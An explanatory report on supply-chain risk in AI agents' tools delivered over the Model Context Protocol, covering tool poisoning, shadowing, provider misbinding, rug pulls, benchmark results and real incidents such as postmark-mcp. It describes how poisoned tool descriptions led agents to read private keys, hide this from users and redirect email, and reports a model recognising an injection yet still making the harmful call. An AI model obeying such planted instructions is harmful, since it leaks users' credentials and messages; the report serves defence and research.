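# Supply-chain risk in AI agents' tools: MCP servers, signed manifests and provenance

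## What is the supply chain behind an agent's tools?

An AI agent is a language model run in a program that lets it choose and call tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function in other software that, for example, reads a file, queries a database or sends an email. The model only produces output such as text, so it calls a tool by producing output in an agreed format, which the surrounding program recognises and carries out.

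People who build agents rarely write all the tools themselves. They get many from software companies, open-source volunteers and colleagues in other departments, as programmers do with code libraries. A tool's supply chain is everything involved in getting it from its author to the agent that uses it, including the libraries the code depends on, the system that builds it, the catalogue that lists it and the machine it runs on. Anyone who controls one of these can change what the agent does.

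Suppliers usually deliver tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched in November 2024. Applications and tool suppliers all use the same set of messages, so a supplier can write a tool once and offer it to many agents. The MCP project, which maintains the standard, has more than 2,500 contributors, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* by Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), two of its lead maintainers.

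### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It runs the model, connects to servers and executes the calls the model selects. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host, wherever the program runs. The host creates a separate client for each server to handle communication with it. Since clients are part of the host, we can usually refer to just the host and the server.

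The two exchange messages in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. A server can also offer documents and prompt templates, but the agent uses tools to take actions.

One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history. This limits what a server receives, but it does much less to limit what a server can show the model, because the host combines the tools of all connected servers into one collection. Text from a weather tool's supplier can appear right next to text from a payroll tool's supplier.

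### One tool, from source code to call

Suppose an accounts department wants its agent to pull the amounts out of supplier invoices, and a developer has written a server that does this. The developer's code may be short because it calls an existing library to read PDF files. That library uses others, which other people maintain.

A build system, often an online service that starts whenever the source code changes, turns the code into a package, which is an archive that users can download and run. The developer publishes the package in a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Users install this package, normally without seeing the source code, and an ordinary download gives them no evidence that the package matches the source.

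The developer can also list the server in the official MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) opened as a preview in September 2025. The registry stores metadata that points to a package or to the address of a running server, but not the code itself, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. An example entry from Model Context Protocol gives an email server's name, title, description and version, and the npm package that contains it. Publishers supply these details themselves. Most hosts are not supposed to read the registry directly. Instead, marketplaces and company catalogues copy its entries, select from or add to them, and pass the result on, so another organisation may have edited an entry before the user sees it.

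A user can install a local MCP server by adding a few lines to a configuration file. In the Model Context Protocol's guide to local servers, those lines configure Claude Desktop to run `npx`, a program that fetches an npm package and starts it, with a flag that confirms the installation automatically. Claude Desktop then starts the server whenever it opens. The guide's example names the package but not a version, so npm determines which release a fresh installation gets.

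Once the server is running, the host sends it a `tools/list` request. The server answers with one definition per tool. For the invoice reader it might be this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "description": "Read a PDF invoice and return the supplier, due date and total.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Location of the PDF file"
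      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool, the description is free text, and the input schema states which arguments a call must contain. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a definition to include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Hosts must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The definition does not contain the tool's code, and the message format does not bind it to any particular code, so a server could keep returning the same definition while running a different program.

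The host then places the definition in the model's context, the text that the model processes when it produces its next output. Hosts with many servers may load definitions only when needed. The model generally has only the description to judge whether a tool suits a request. This reliance makes tool poisoning possible, in which someone puts instructions aimed at the model in a tool definition. Names do little to distinguish suppliers. Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and the names servers give themselves may not be unique either. The project recommends that hosts add their own prefixes to tool names.

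When the user asks what the company owes its printer, the model selects `read_invoice` and fills in a file path. The host may show the user the request before sending it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The host then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, the server runs its code, and the result goes back through the host into the model's context. By the time the model answers, the supplier's text has entered that context twice, first as the tool's definition before any call and then as the result of the call.

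### Local and remote servers

The invoice reader in this example is a local server, a process on the user's own machine. It runs with the permissions of the user's account, so it can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand, as the installation guide warns. The input schema requires the path of one PDF, but it only describes the format of a request, and the process could still open any other file the user can open. The guide's own example, a server for managing files, takes a list of permitted directories, but the server's own code applies the list. A malicious server could ignore such a list, so a reliable limit has to be enforced from outside the server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends running local servers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts their access to files and the network.

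The same developer could instead run the program on a rented machine and give users a web address. This is a remote server. Its code never reaches the user, so there is no package to inspect or compare with an earlier one. But the program also has no direct access to the user's disk. It receives what the host sends it, which for this tool would have to be the invoice itself. Often it also receives permission to act on the user's account with an online service.

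When Claude uses a remote server, Anthropic makes the connection from its own infrastructure, not from the user's computer. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner adds the connector for the whole organisation and members then sign in with their own accounts, so one decision about a supplier can cover everyone in the organisation.

Local and remote servers also differ in how they change. *Why MCP security is different* points out that a remote operator can rewrite tool descriptions at any time. A local server's package changes only when the user installs an update, though this gives less protection if the installation command doesn't specify a version. Some local servers also rely on remote services. A local invoice reader, for example, may well send each PDF to an online text-recognition service, which makes part of the tool remote even if it is configured as local.

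### Who can alter the tool

Several people and organisations can change the invoice reader, some of whom its users will never have heard of.

| Who | What they control | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The source code and tool definitions | Make the tool send a copy of every invoice elsewhere |
| Dependency maintainer | A library inside the server, such as the PDF reader | Do the same without touching the author's code |
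| Operator of the build system | The step from source code to package | Add code to the package that the source lacks |
| Package registry | The files that users download | Deliver a different file under the same name |
| MCP registry or marketplace | The entry that points to the server | Direct new users to another package or address |
| Hosting provider | The machine behind a remote server | Replace the running program or read what it receives |
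| Domain owner | The internet name in a remote server's address | Send requests to a different machine |

This matters even if all of them are honest. An outsider who steals a maintainer's password can do whatever the maintainer can, and a stranger can register a domain that its owner forgets to renew. The domain matters to the catalogue as well as to the connection, because the official registry ties a server's name to a GitHub account or a domain.

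A user of the local version depends on everything in the first five rows of the table. The remote version adds the last two rows, and the user no longer downloads a package from a registry, though the operator probably downloaded many to build the service. Choosing a remote server therefore moves most of the chain out of the user's sight without shortening it much.

Checks on this chain mostly test whether some bytes have changed and identify who vouches for them. They are built on hashes, signatures and keys.

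A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file's bytes. In practice, changing even one byte changes the hash, so anyone who recorded the hash of an approved package can tell whether a later download is identical.

A digital signature is a value that a publisher computes from a file and a secret number called the private key. It lets others check that someone holding that key signed that exact file.

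A public key is the counterpart of the private key, and the publisher can share it freely. Anyone can use it to check the publisher's signatures, but using it to make new ones is infeasible.

### The protocol since July 2026

The current specification is version 2026-07-28. Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, a host began with a handshake in which both sides stated their versions and abilities. A remote server could then issue a session identifier, which the host had to attach to every later request. In the new version, a single self-contained request replaces this exchange, as Model Context Protocol (2026) showed when it published the release candidate.

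Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the removal of the handshake and the session identifier. Each request now carries the protocol version and the host's capabilities, so when a service runs many copies of a server, any of them can answer. Servers must support a new request, `server/discover`, which returns their supported versions, capabilities and identity, but hosts don't have to send it. The identity is only a self-reported name and version, which helps with debugging but isn't evidence of who operates the server.

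Hosts can now cache tool lists. Each reply to `tools/list` includes `ttlMs`, which sets how many milliseconds the host may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope`, which determines whether intermediaries that serve several users may keep a copy. In the project's example, the list stays fresh for five minutes, during which a host can be using a definition that the server has already replaced. The host can ask for notices of changes, but it relies on the server to send them.

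The new rules make it somewhat easier to compare today's tools with the ones previously approved. A server may no longer vary its list from one connection to the next, and it should return the tools in a stable order. It may still change the list over time and show different tools to callers with different permissions, so a difference between two users' lists does not by itself indicate tampering. Because the protocol no longer has an opening handshake, each host has to choose when to check a server.

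### How widely agents use MCP

When it released the new specification in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to 500 million downloads a month of its main software development kits, the ready-made code developers use to build hosts and servers. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure was more than 700 million by late November, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of people involved, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are closer to actual use. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), from the Linux Foundation body that now looks after the protocol, reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level.

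The number of suppliers has grown too. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), in a November 2026 update, counted 64,935 servers in the official registry. Anthropic's curated directory for Claude held just over 950 in July, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An agent's owner who looks beyond such a directory can choose from tens of thousands of servers.

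### Agent skills

An agent may load third-party skills as well as tools. A skill is a package of written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts that the agent can run. For example, a skill for invoices might explain how the company checks tax numbers and include a script that adds up the totals. The agent reads the instructions into the model's context when a task calls for them. If it runs the script, the script has whatever access the agent's environment allows.

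A skill has authors, hosts and catalogues much as a server does, and many of the same people can alter it. Skills are harder to review in at least one respect, because they consist largely of instructions to the model. Such instructions look out of place in a tool description, but in a skill a reviewer has to judge whether they are good. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog in 2026 that Anthropic had given the skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation. Faisal lists "Skills over MCP" among the features that Anthropic announced for MCP's second anniversary, so skills and tools have begun to reach agents by the same route.

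## Why is a tool discovered at run time riskier than an ordinary software dependency?

A developer who needs to read PDF files in a Python program looks for a library on PyPI, skims its documentation and writes a line that imports it by name. A lock file, which lists the exact release of every library the program uses, can then keep the program on that release until someone decides to update. A malicious library is dangerous because its code can do whatever the program can do, but its documentation has no effect on the running program.

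Much less is settled in advance with an MCP tool than with an ordinary dependency. Schlapbach (2026) explains in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* that developers traditionally decide at build time which functions a program will call, whereas with MCP the model finds them at run time, and new tools can appear in the middle of a session. The model then composes each call from the user's request and whatever tool definitions the host has loaded at that moment.

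*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) therefore treats a server as more than an installed package. A reviewer needs to know which component is present and what its names, descriptions and schemas can lead the agent to do.

| | Library from npm or PyPI | Tool from an MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | A developer, when writing the program | The model, for each request |
| What identifies it | A name unique in its registry, usually with a version | A name unique only within its server |
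| What its documentation does | Informs people | Enters the model's context and can change what the agent does |
| When it changes | When someone installs another release | On a remote server, whenever the operator likes |
| Where its code runs | Inside the program, with the program's permissions | In a separate process or on another machine |

A tool runs in a separate process or on a separate machine, so it is much easier to confine than a library inside a program. Its extra risk comes from the other differences between the two.

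### Text that attacks without malicious code

The model receives a tool's description when the host loads it, before anyone calls the tool. The model processes the description together with the user's request, and the message format cannot mark it as only a description of the tool. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), calls these description fields a "semantic attack surface". Anyone who can write in them can influence the agent without changing any executable code.

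Tool poisoning got its name from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), a demonstration by the agent-security company Invariant Labs. The company's researchers wrote a server with a tool called `add`, whose code only returned the sum of two numbers. But the tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents in a spare text argument. One file held the settings for the user's other MCP servers, often including credentials, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote machines. The researchers also included an instruction to keep the user occupied with an explanation of arithmetic.

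The agent in Cursor, a code editor, did all of this. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the stolen key was not visible. A reviewer who searched the tool's code for file access would have found none, because the agent read the files using abilities it already had.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one with another `add` tool. The `add` tool's description falsely said that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send all messages to one particular address. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attack works without the agent calling the malicious tool, so a list of the tools used would contain only the trusted one.

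*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark to measure how often attacks using poisoned tool definitions work, which two experiments on one editor could not show. It used 45 live MCP servers with 353 tools and contained 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless request with a poisoned definition placed among the server's real ones. Some of the poisoned tools imitated a common function, such as telling the time. Others posed as a background check that applied to every file operation, or gave a rule for changing one argument of another tool, such as the recipient of a message. An attack counted as successful only if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action, and as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool instead.

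Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Even the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attributed to better instruction-following.

That pattern no longer holds in every case. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model through eleven agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, and through OpenAI's plain programming interface, for 9,720 combinations in all. MCPTox had recorded only the calls a model proposed, but this study ran the tools in a workspace with a planted secret. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and logged everything it received.

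Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs, but the models differed enormously.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so being newer or larger doesn't by itself make a model more resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company invests in alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended.

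DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate exceeded 60% in MCPTox but was only 3.6% here, a gap probably due more to differences between the tests than to the model. Only 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful demonstrably delivered the planted secret to the attacker's server. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. The rest were mostly calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but sent nothing over the network. Because the scenarios came from published attacks, some models may have seen similar ones in training, so a low success rate doesn't guarantee resistance to new attacks.

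A model may recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

The frameworks added almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that checked a description before passing it to the model. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The two that did better did so because of features designed for other purposes. An agent's protection against tool poisoning therefore depends mainly on which model it runs, and a company that switches to a cheaper model can change that protection without realizing it.

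Better models mostly help against suspicious wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with three newer ones on a related system, in which web pages offer tools to agents. The newer models were less susceptible to several attacks that relied on how a description was phrased, and the average success rate of one such attack fell from 74% to 59%. But in two attacks that needed only the presence of a malicious tool, the newer models still failed 94% and 100% of the time, so an attacker who can get a tool chosen may not need to write anything suspicious.

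### A familiar name from the wrong server

Suppose a host connects to two servers that can both fetch a dataset. The model chooses between their tools by comparing each tool's name, description and schema with the request. Each server's operator wrote those fields, and anyone can copy them. A request meant for one provider's tool can therefore go to another's, a failure that Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) call provider misbinding in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. An attacker can cause it by running a server that the same host also uses, without breaking into anything.

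Their legitimate server offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, which took a dataset's identifier and a destination. A second server, playing the attacker, offered one competing tool, which they varied in three respects:

- its name was either unrelated or an exact copy;
- its description was unrelated, copied, or "authority-enhanced", meaning that it described the same task and added claims such as official verification;
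- its schema either accepted the arguments the task needed or asked for unrelated ones.

The researchers combined two names, three descriptions and two schemas into twelve conditions. For each condition, they phrased the same request in ten ways and ran every phrasing five times, for 50 trials per model. Half of the phrasings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. The five models were DeepSeek V3, Qwen3.7 Max, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.

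In each trial, the model could choose the attacker's tool, choose the legitimate tool, request clarification or make no call, though the last never happened. The violation rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, and the clarification rate is the share in which it asked the user or declined to choose.

Every model chose the legitimate tool every time in four conditions, all of which combined an unrelated name with either an unrelated description or a schema that did not fit the task. So the presence of a second server does no harm by itself. For the other eight conditions, the table gives the violation rate and then the clarification rate, both in per cent.

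| Name | Description | Schema fits | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Copied | Yes | 22 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated | Authority | Yes | 50 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 42 / 56 | 0 / 22 |
| Copied | Unrelated | No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 |
| Copied | Unrelated | Yes | 28 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 60 / 22 | 0 / 22 |
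| Copied | Copied | No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 22 |
| Copied | Copied | Yes | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 84 / 16 | 6 / 94 |
| Copied | Authority | No | 56 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 52 | 0 / 24 |
| Copied | Authority | Yes | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 70 / 30 | 26 / 74 |

The schema made the largest difference, while a copied name alone achieved almost nothing. When both the name and description were copied, the average violation rate was zero if the schema did not fit and 78% if it did. Even with an unrelated name, an attacker's tool with a fitting schema and a few claims of authority succeeded in half of DeepSeek V3's trials and 42% of Gemini's.

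The row in which the attacker copied everything is odd. The two tools looked the same to the model, so a random choice would have favoured the attacker about half the time, yet three models chose the attacker's tool in all 50 trials. Something other than the advertised text must have decided it, perhaps the order of the list or the way the client handled duplicate names. The paper's further tests vary the names, the descriptions and the number of attacking tools, so they leave this open. (Gemini's rates in that row are 88 and 12 where the paper reports those further tests.)

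Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the conditions with five unrelated names and five authority-enhanced descriptions, and the results suggest that the main findings don't depend on one particular string. GPT-5.4, however, was sensitive to the name. When the tool had an unrelated name, an authority-enhanced description and a fitting schema, the model's violation rate averaged 25% across the five names, up from 4% with the original one. Another test let the attacker offer up to ten tools at once. With a copied name, an unrelated description and a fitting schema, the violation rate rose from 40% to 100% for Qwen3.7 Max but fell from 28% to zero for DeepSeek V3, so more tools do not always help the attacker.

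Claude Sonnet 5 looks much safer than the others. It asked for clarification in 94% of trials when the attacker copied everything. Asking is better than silently using the wrong server, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. In the paper's notation, a tool *t* reaches the client as a name *n(t)*, a description *d(t)*, a schema *σ(t)* and other metadata *m(t)*, but without the provider's verified identity, *p(t)*. The attacker can copy the first four exactly, and then no model, however capable, can infer the provider's identity from them.

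Asking the user only helps if the user knows more than the model. A user who sees two tools called `data_fetch_and_store` with the same description can't tell which one to trust. Displaying the names that the servers gave themselves doesn't solve this, because the attacker chose one of those names. And when an agent works through a queue overnight, no user is available to ask.

The host is in a better position because it knows which connection each definition came from. It can add its own label for the server to each tool name, as the MCP project recommends, or refuse duplicate names. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses duplicates, which blocked all 14 of their scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. Neither measure stops an attacker who picks a different name and describes the task more persuasively. To prevent that, the host also needs to know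 which provider the user meant and have some evidence that the connection leads to that provider.

The experiment covers one task and five models in a setting designed to be ambiguous, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in daily use. It does show that when two servers offer the same thing, the model's choice is no evidence of who will receive the request.

### A definition that changes after approval

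Even if a user picks the right server and finds nothing wrong in its tool definitions, the operator can change them later. Invariant Labs called a harmful change of this kind a rug pull and compared it to PyPI packages that turn malicious after people come to trust them.

A small change to a tool's description can expose confidential data. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, by gkanellopoulos, gives the example of a tool that searches company documents by keyword. After some days of normal use, its description gains a sentence asking for the full text of each document in the response, where summaries would do. The change looks like an improvement, but if the host logs or forwards its responses, confidential documents end up in places that previously received only summaries. An encrypted connection and a valid login don't prevent this, because they confirm which server the host has reached, and the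 changed description comes from that server.

The July 2026 version of the protocol introduced caching for tool lists, which affects when a host notices that a tool has changed. *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that the project adopted, sets out the rules. Suppose an accounts department uses a remote invoice reader whose tool list stays fresh for five minutes. One morning the reader's operator adds an argument to `read_invoice` that asks for recent correspondence with the supplier.

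| Time | What happens | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The user approves `read_invoice`, and the host caches the tool list | The definition that the user approved |
| 9:02 | The operator changes the definition | Nothing, unless the server sends a notice that its list has changed |
| 9:04 | The user asks about an invoice, and the host uses the cached definition | Still nothing, even if the server already runs different code |
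| 9:05 | The cached list expires | Only that its copy is now stale |
| 9:10 | The user asks about another invoice, and the host fetches the list again | The new definition and a new expiry time |

The host checks whether the list is fresh when it next needs it, so it doesn't have to fetch anything at 9:05. The reply at 9:10 contains the current definitions but doesn't mark the one that changed or include the old version. If the host kept the 9:00 version, or a hash of it, it can detect the change itself. The proposal specifies when the host should fetch the list again but doesn't mention asking the user again.

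A notice at 9:02 would have gotten the new definition to the host sooner, but an attacker can choose not to send one. Even when a notice is sent, it only prompts the host to fetch the tool list, and the user may never hear of it.

McCaffrey considers the security risk of caching minimal, since a host can ignore the expiry time. That seems right for rug pulls, because an attacker gains little from a host that keeps using an old definition. The delay matters more when a supplier fixes a poisoned description, because hosts and shared gateways that serve many users may keep using the poisoned copy until it expires. Many hosts will have no such delay, because servers built with the official Python kit mark their lists as stale immediately unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

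Shaikh and Montaruli reported the rug pull to the maintainers of the MCP software development kit, who rejected the report and replied that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". Their objection to relying on the notification is reasonable, but a person reviewing a call sees at most the tool's name and some arguments, and has no reason to suspect that the tool's definition has changed.

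Some hosts don't ask the user to approve every call. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a host might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, but ask for confirmation if the tool is marked "destructive". The server supplies these marks in the tool's definition. A rug pull can therefore change both the tool and its mark, so that the user never sees the confirmation request that might have exposed the change.

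In September 2026, *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined how eight products, including host applications and development kits, respond when an approved tool starts to accept more arguments or a wider range of values. None of the six products whose response could be determined asked for approval again. Visual Studio Code, for instance, ties approvals to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so they remain valid after the change. One development kit can report changed tools if the developer turns that option on. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor did not make clear how they respond.

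Such changes need not be malicious. In release 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server for running commands on the user's machine, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit. Release 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so programmers would usually consider the change backward compatible. But if a company had written its rules about safe commands for one shell, the agent could now choose another.

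Asking the user about every change has a drawback too, because there would be so many questions. Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 servers, published over 21 months. A host that asked again after any change to an existing tool's definition would have asked 2,004 times. They propose asking only when the new schema might allow something the old one did not, which would reduce this to 645 questions. They worry that people would approve even that many without reading them.

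The saving also carries a risk, because the proposed rule lets through all 807 of the 2,004 changes that affected only a description or a title. Tool poisoning happens in that text. Neither approach would catch a server that changes its behaviour without changing its definition.

Looking the tool up in a catalogue doesn't help much. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out that the official registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so its data cannot show whether one has changed. Even in the fields the registry does version, 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers.

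### Catalogues that open up as the conversation goes on

A host can currently fetch a server's whole list of tools and inspect it, but that may change for large servers. According to the latest Model Context Protocol roadmap, work is starting on "progressive discovery", in which a server first offers a small entry point and reveals more of its catalogue as the conversation narrows. Today, a server with a hundred tools puts a hundred definitions in the model's context before the user has asked anything, and models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows.

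The project has not settled a design, so any account of the risks is partly guesswork, but one difficulty seems hard to avoid. A user who approves a server at the start would approve only an entry point. Most of the tool definitions would arrive later, in the middle of a task, when people are least inclined to stop and read them. A reviewer would also have to explore the catalogue to see what it contains. If the server can vary the tools it reveals according to the conversation, it could show a reviewer harmless ones and keep a poisoned one for requests that mention payroll, for example.

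Progressive discovery could also reduce the risk of shadowing, which works because a poisoned description sits in the context during unrelated tasks. If the host loads fewer definitions, fewer can interfere. The overall effect will depend largely on whether hosts can obtain the complete catalogue for inspection even when the model sees only part of it.

### Is this just prompt injection, or just package risk?

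Software companies have made versions of this objection when researchers reported such problems. Microsoft rejected a report from Shaikh and Montaruli about its AutoGen framework because an attacker "must already control the MCP server", and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Haystack's maker, deepset, replied that users should vet a third-party server as they would any other third-party interface. On this view, a malicious server is an ordinary bad supplier, and a malicious description is an ordinary prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model will read.

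Invariant Labs described tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach the model through outside material such as a web page. Both work because models do not reliably separate instructions from information. Attacks long used against software packages also work on MCP servers. For example, the email server postmark-mcp became harmful through an ordinary code update.

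In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues took attack texts that other benchmarks had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions, where almost none of them worked. Researchers who consider tool poisoning a separate threat often cite this result, and *MCP-ITP* (2026) cites results of this kind for the same purpose, but they seem a weak reason. Wang and colleagues explain that the old texts contained only a harmful action, while a description also has to state when to act and give a plausible excuse. Attackers can learn this quickly, and it shows only that the wording has to differ, not that the attacks exploit a different weakness.

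The position of the text matters more, because a poisoned tool description can be in the context for every request while the server is connected, including requests that concern other suppliers' tools, whereas a poisoned web page affects only an agent that happens to read it. However, a host receives a tool's definition before using it, so it can examine the definition, store it and compare it with the next one, which it cannot do with the result of a search that nobody has run yet.

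Provider misbinding doesn't fit the prompt-injection label well, because the attacker's definition may contain no instruction and no false statement about what the tool does. It may be an exact copy of an honest definition, leaving nothing for a filter that looks for suspicious text to detect. The attack most closely resembles a package attack in which someone publishes malicious code under a familiar name. Anbiaee and colleagues make this comparison and note that package systems came to tie names to authenticated publishers.

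Package registries have already dealt with names that stay the same while the content changes, so their remedies are useful for MCP. *Same Name, Different Server* lists them, including releases that nobody can alter, evidence of provenance and a way to signal that a release has been withdrawn. MCP could adopt all of these for servers distributed as packages. They are harder to apply to a remote server, because it has no release for the user to keep.

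deepset's advice to vet servers like any other interface is sensible, but it assumes that a supplier's influence ends with its own product. If a weather service behaves badly, a conventional program gets a wrong forecast. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, a tool for adding numbers changed who received the user's email. Somebody who vets a server for an agent therefore has to consider everything else connected to that agent, and has to do so again when the definitions change.

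## What attacks on agents' tools have taken place?

Security companies discovered most of the known attacks on agents' tools, and most of these companies sell protection against such attacks. Their accounts of what the malicious code did are fairly reliable, because they usually publish the code or describe how they tested it, but their estimates of how many people it harmed are much less reliable. Some widely reported cases are weaknesses that researchers found, with no sign that anyone had exploited them.

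| Case | Date | Point of entry | Attack or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | June 2025 | Hosting service | Weakness |
| postmark-mcp | September 2025 | Imitation package on npm | Attack |
| Postman's MCP server | November 2025 | Genuine package on npm | Attack |
| Skills on ClawHub | From January 2026 | Skill marketplace | Attack |
| Start-up of local servers | April 2026 | Host's configuration | Weakness |
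| Deadbugz | August 2026 | Proposed changes to GitHub projects | Attack, no known victims |
| Planted AGENTS.md file | October 2026 | Folder where the agent starts | Attack, blocked |
| Mittwald | Reported November 2026 | A company's own remote server | Attack |
| Fake exchange servers | Reported November 2026 | GitHub repositories | Attack |

### Packages on npm

Postmark sends email for other businesses. By September 2025 it had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub but, as it later confirmed, not on npm. On 15 September a developer using the name phanpak published a copy on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Release 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied outgoing emails to an outside address.

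The security company Koi discovered this when its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from the machines of people who had already installed it.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the package's first release to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful one to 17 September, so the package was clean for only about two days. It then stayed on npm for up to eight more days, and many of its users may never have had a clean release. Koi, however, describes a trusted tool that turned malicious, stressing that fifteen releases worked flawlessly and warning that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it changes.

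Koi estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed both the share in active use (a fifth) and the number of emails each organisation sent. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, which may include downloads of clean releases and downloads by automated systems. Neither figure measures how many people sent email through a harmful release.

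Snyk published the code of release 1.0.18, which shows that an agent would have seen little sign of the blind copy. The tool's definition had no field for one, and the server's reply to the model named only the intended recipient. The server still identified itself as version 1.0.0. The added line blind-copied ordinary emails but not those sent from a template, so Koi's statement that the server copied every email is slightly too broad.

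Checking Postmark's documentation would have exposed the package on the first day, because the company had no npm package to list. Pinning one of the early releases would also have kept out the added line, but comparing tool definitions would not have detected it.

Two months later, malicious code got into a genuine package from Postman, an unrelated company with a similar name. *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that a self-spreading program called Sha1-Hulud infected `@postman/postman-mcp-server` with code that stole access tokens. Checking the publisher's name would not have revealed the attack, because the package was Postman's own.

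Pinning an earlier release would have kept the infected one out, but it doesn't necessarily pin the libraries that a server depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned servers silently fetched new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight.

### Fake servers on GitHub

Some malicious servers attack the user's computer directly, without needing to influence the model. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro described two servers on GitHub that supposedly let an agent check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) explains that users copied the code and added the server to their agent's configuration, as instructed. As soon as the host started the server, the server began installing Beretta, a malicious program that steals data,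 and a clipboard hijacker, a type of program that replaces a copied wallet address with the attacker's.

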